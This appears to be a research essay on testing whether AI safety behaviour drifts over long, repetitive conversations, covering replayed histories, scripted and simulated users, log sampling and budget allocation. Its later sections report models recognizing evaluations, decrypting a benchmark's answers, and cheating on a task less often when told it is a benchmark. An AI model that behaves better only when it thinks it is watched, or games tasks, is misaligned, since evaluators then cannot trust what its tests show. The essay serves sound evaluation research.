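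Depending on the software, a model that reasons before each label may also keep some of that hidden reasoning in its context. In some audit sessions, Anthropic's investigators inserted reasoning text as well as visible replies. Commercial users can't do this, so outside researchers may be unable to recreate the full context.

As a compromise, researchers could record live conversations with the tested model and replay copies of them. They could keep one copy unchanged, replace the model's replies with varied ones in another, and replace the user's messages in a third. The original replies would come from the tested model, and the expensive live run would happen only once. However, the edited copies might contain mismatched questions and answers, so each replacement would have to fit the messages around it.

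If prewritten conversation histories show no effect, a smaller live test is still worthwhile because the model's behavior might change only when it writes the replies itself. If they do show an effect, the live test can check whether it occurs in normal use.

### Fixed scripts and simulated users

Most multi-turn safety tests use a simulated user because harmful conversations depend on how the user reacts to a refusal. But a monotonous user barely reacts. A program that sends 200 invoices, for example, doesn't change its wording after a refusal, so a fixed script imitates it realistically and costs little to run.

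A simulated user is also a language model reading the same growing conversation, so it could drift, fall into a loop or start applying more pressure. A change in the tested model's replies could then result from a change in the user's messages. SPINE, for instance, instructed its simulated user never to repeat an argument.

Fixed scripts have limits too, because they can't respond to the model's questions. If the model asks which currency an invoice uses and the script sends the next invoice, the conversation stops making sense, and the model may reasonably change its behavior. Researchers could write tasks that need no clarification and discard conversations where the model asks a question. But if long conversations lead to more questions, discarding those conversations would hide part of the drift, so researchers should report how many they discard in each condition.

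An evaluation can also combine the two methods. A script could supply the 200 monotonous rounds, and then a simulated user could make the harmful request and try to talk the model out of refusing. This would show whether monotony makes a model easier to persuade, which a single request could miss.

### Sampling from usage logs

A designed experiment can show that repetition has an effect, but measuring how often people have repetitive conversations requires the developer's usage logs. The developer could run a program that records each conversation's number of turns, total length, broad topic and similarity between successive messages, without keeping the text. Another program could then generate new conversations with the same features.

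How common long conversations appear depends on whether an evaluation samples conversations or individual replies. If 1% of conversations contain 200 replies and the rest contain four, the long ones would seem negligible in a random sample of conversations, but about a third of randomly sampled replies would come from them.

Privacy limits this approach because an unusual conversation can identify a person even without its text. Very few people, for example, will have sent the same word 4,000 times. A developer could report only patterns that appear among at least 100 users, but this would exclude some of the rare conversations the sampling is meant to find. Grouping conversations into broad categories, such as "over 500 nearly identical messages," would keep some of them in the report.

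Ding and colleagues instead collected coding sessions from people who consented, and redacted the text before release. This preserves real details, but people who donate their sessions may use models differently from others. Business customers might also refuse to share data, and much repetitive work probably comes from their automated systems.

Once the developer knows how common each type of conversation is, it has to decide how many tests to give each. Testing in proportion to frequency would neglect rare but dangerous conversations. A better rule for estimating total harm is to make the number of tests proportional to

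$$f\,h\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $f$ is the type's share of conversations, $h$ is the harm from a failure, and $p$ is a rough estimate of the failure rate from a pilot test.

Suppose ordinary chats make up 99% of conversations and fail 0.1% of the time, while long repetitive ones make up 1%, fail 3% of the time, and do ten times as much harm per failure. The long conversations then cause about 75% of the expected harm, and by this rule they should get about 35% of the tests.

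If a long test costs 100 times as much as a short one, the adjusted rule divides each weight by the square root of the test's cost. This lowers the long conversations' share of the tests to about 5%, though they would still use about 85% of the money. The allocation depends on the estimate of $p$, and nobody has a good estimate for long monotonous conversations.

### Whether the model can tell

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves better because it recognizes the test. Simulated users may make a test easier to recognize. Anthropic tested whether models could tell simulated users from real ones, using real coding sessions from its own staff. A model summarized the user's persona and each message, and another step expanded the summaries into full messages. A judge then saw the real and imitation versions and estimated the probability that each was the human one. Claude Haiku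 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each served as both imitator and judge.

More capable models were better at identifying the real messages, and they improved at this faster than at writing convincing imitations. Mythos Preview's imitations used long file paths, natural typos, short messages and commands with no explanation. Haiku 4.5 often mistook those features for signs of AI writing.

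The test probably overstates how often a model would notice an imitation during a conversation. The judge had the real transcript beside the imitation and was told to tell them apart, whereas a model in conversation sees only one version and has other tasks. On the other hand, the imitator worked from summaries of real messages, which most simulated users don't have.

Monotonous conversations are easier to simulate realistically because a scripted "hi" is identical to one typed by a person, and a real stream of invoices usually comes from a program anyway. But the pattern can still look suspicious, especially if a request for weapon instructions suddenly follows 200 invoices. An equally sudden but harmless request, such as one for a poem, would show how the model reacts to the change of subject alone.

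### Signs that models recognize tests

Recent models sometimes notice that they are taking a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Models could also recognize a safety test that has been public for a while, so a test of monotonous conversations should use new probe questions.

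Anthropic also looks for such awareness in models' internal activity during its audits. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses these figures and points out that they don't measure whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

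In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small and the result is tentative, since it comes from one task, but it suggests that a newer model can seem safer than it is if it recognizes the test.

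The main concern for research on drift is that whether a model recognizes a test might depend on the conversation's length or repetition. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that episode length was one of two important influences on how often the model mentioned being graded. Early in training, it did so in most of the long coding episodes. This could be because longer episodes give the model more chances to mention a grader. But if 200 identical messages made a model more suspicious than 200 varied ones, it might behave more carefully after the identical messages, and evaluators would miss a real weakness.

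To check whether the model recognizes repetitive conversations as tests, researchers could tell it in half of each condition's conversations that it is taking a safety test. If this lowered the failure rate after varied messages but not after repeated ones, the model might already have recognized the repetitive conversations as tests. It might instead be ignoring such statements after repeated messages, so researchers should also look at its reasoning or internal activity.

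### Whether rare conversations deserve the budget

There are good reasons to spend the money elsewhere. Most people will never send a model hundreds of nearly identical messages, and those who do are usually processing data rather than seeking help with a crime. Someone who wants a harmful answer can find faster methods than sending 200 invoices first. Ordinary multi-turn tests already find many failures, such as the 54% score on suicide and self-harm, and fixing those would help more people.

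Better training might also prevent failures in rare cases without special tests. If a model learns good reasons to refuse harmful requests, those reasons still apply after it has processed 200 invoices.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that training carries over to unusual situations. Training might change a model's behavior only in situations like those it was trained on. If most safety training uses short or varied conversations, good behavior in those is limited evidence of how a model will behave in the 200th round of a repetitive task. But the same could be true of any kind of unusual conversation, such as one in a less common language, so this isn't a reason to test monotonous conversations first.

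Monotonous conversations are easy to test because they need no clever attacker and a short program can generate thousands of them. A first experiment with written histories costs a little over $200, so the cost objection applies mainly to large live tests. A developer could run the written histories on every new model and pay for live conversations only when the repeated messages produce more failures than the varied ones, apart from an occasional small live check in case the written histories miss something.
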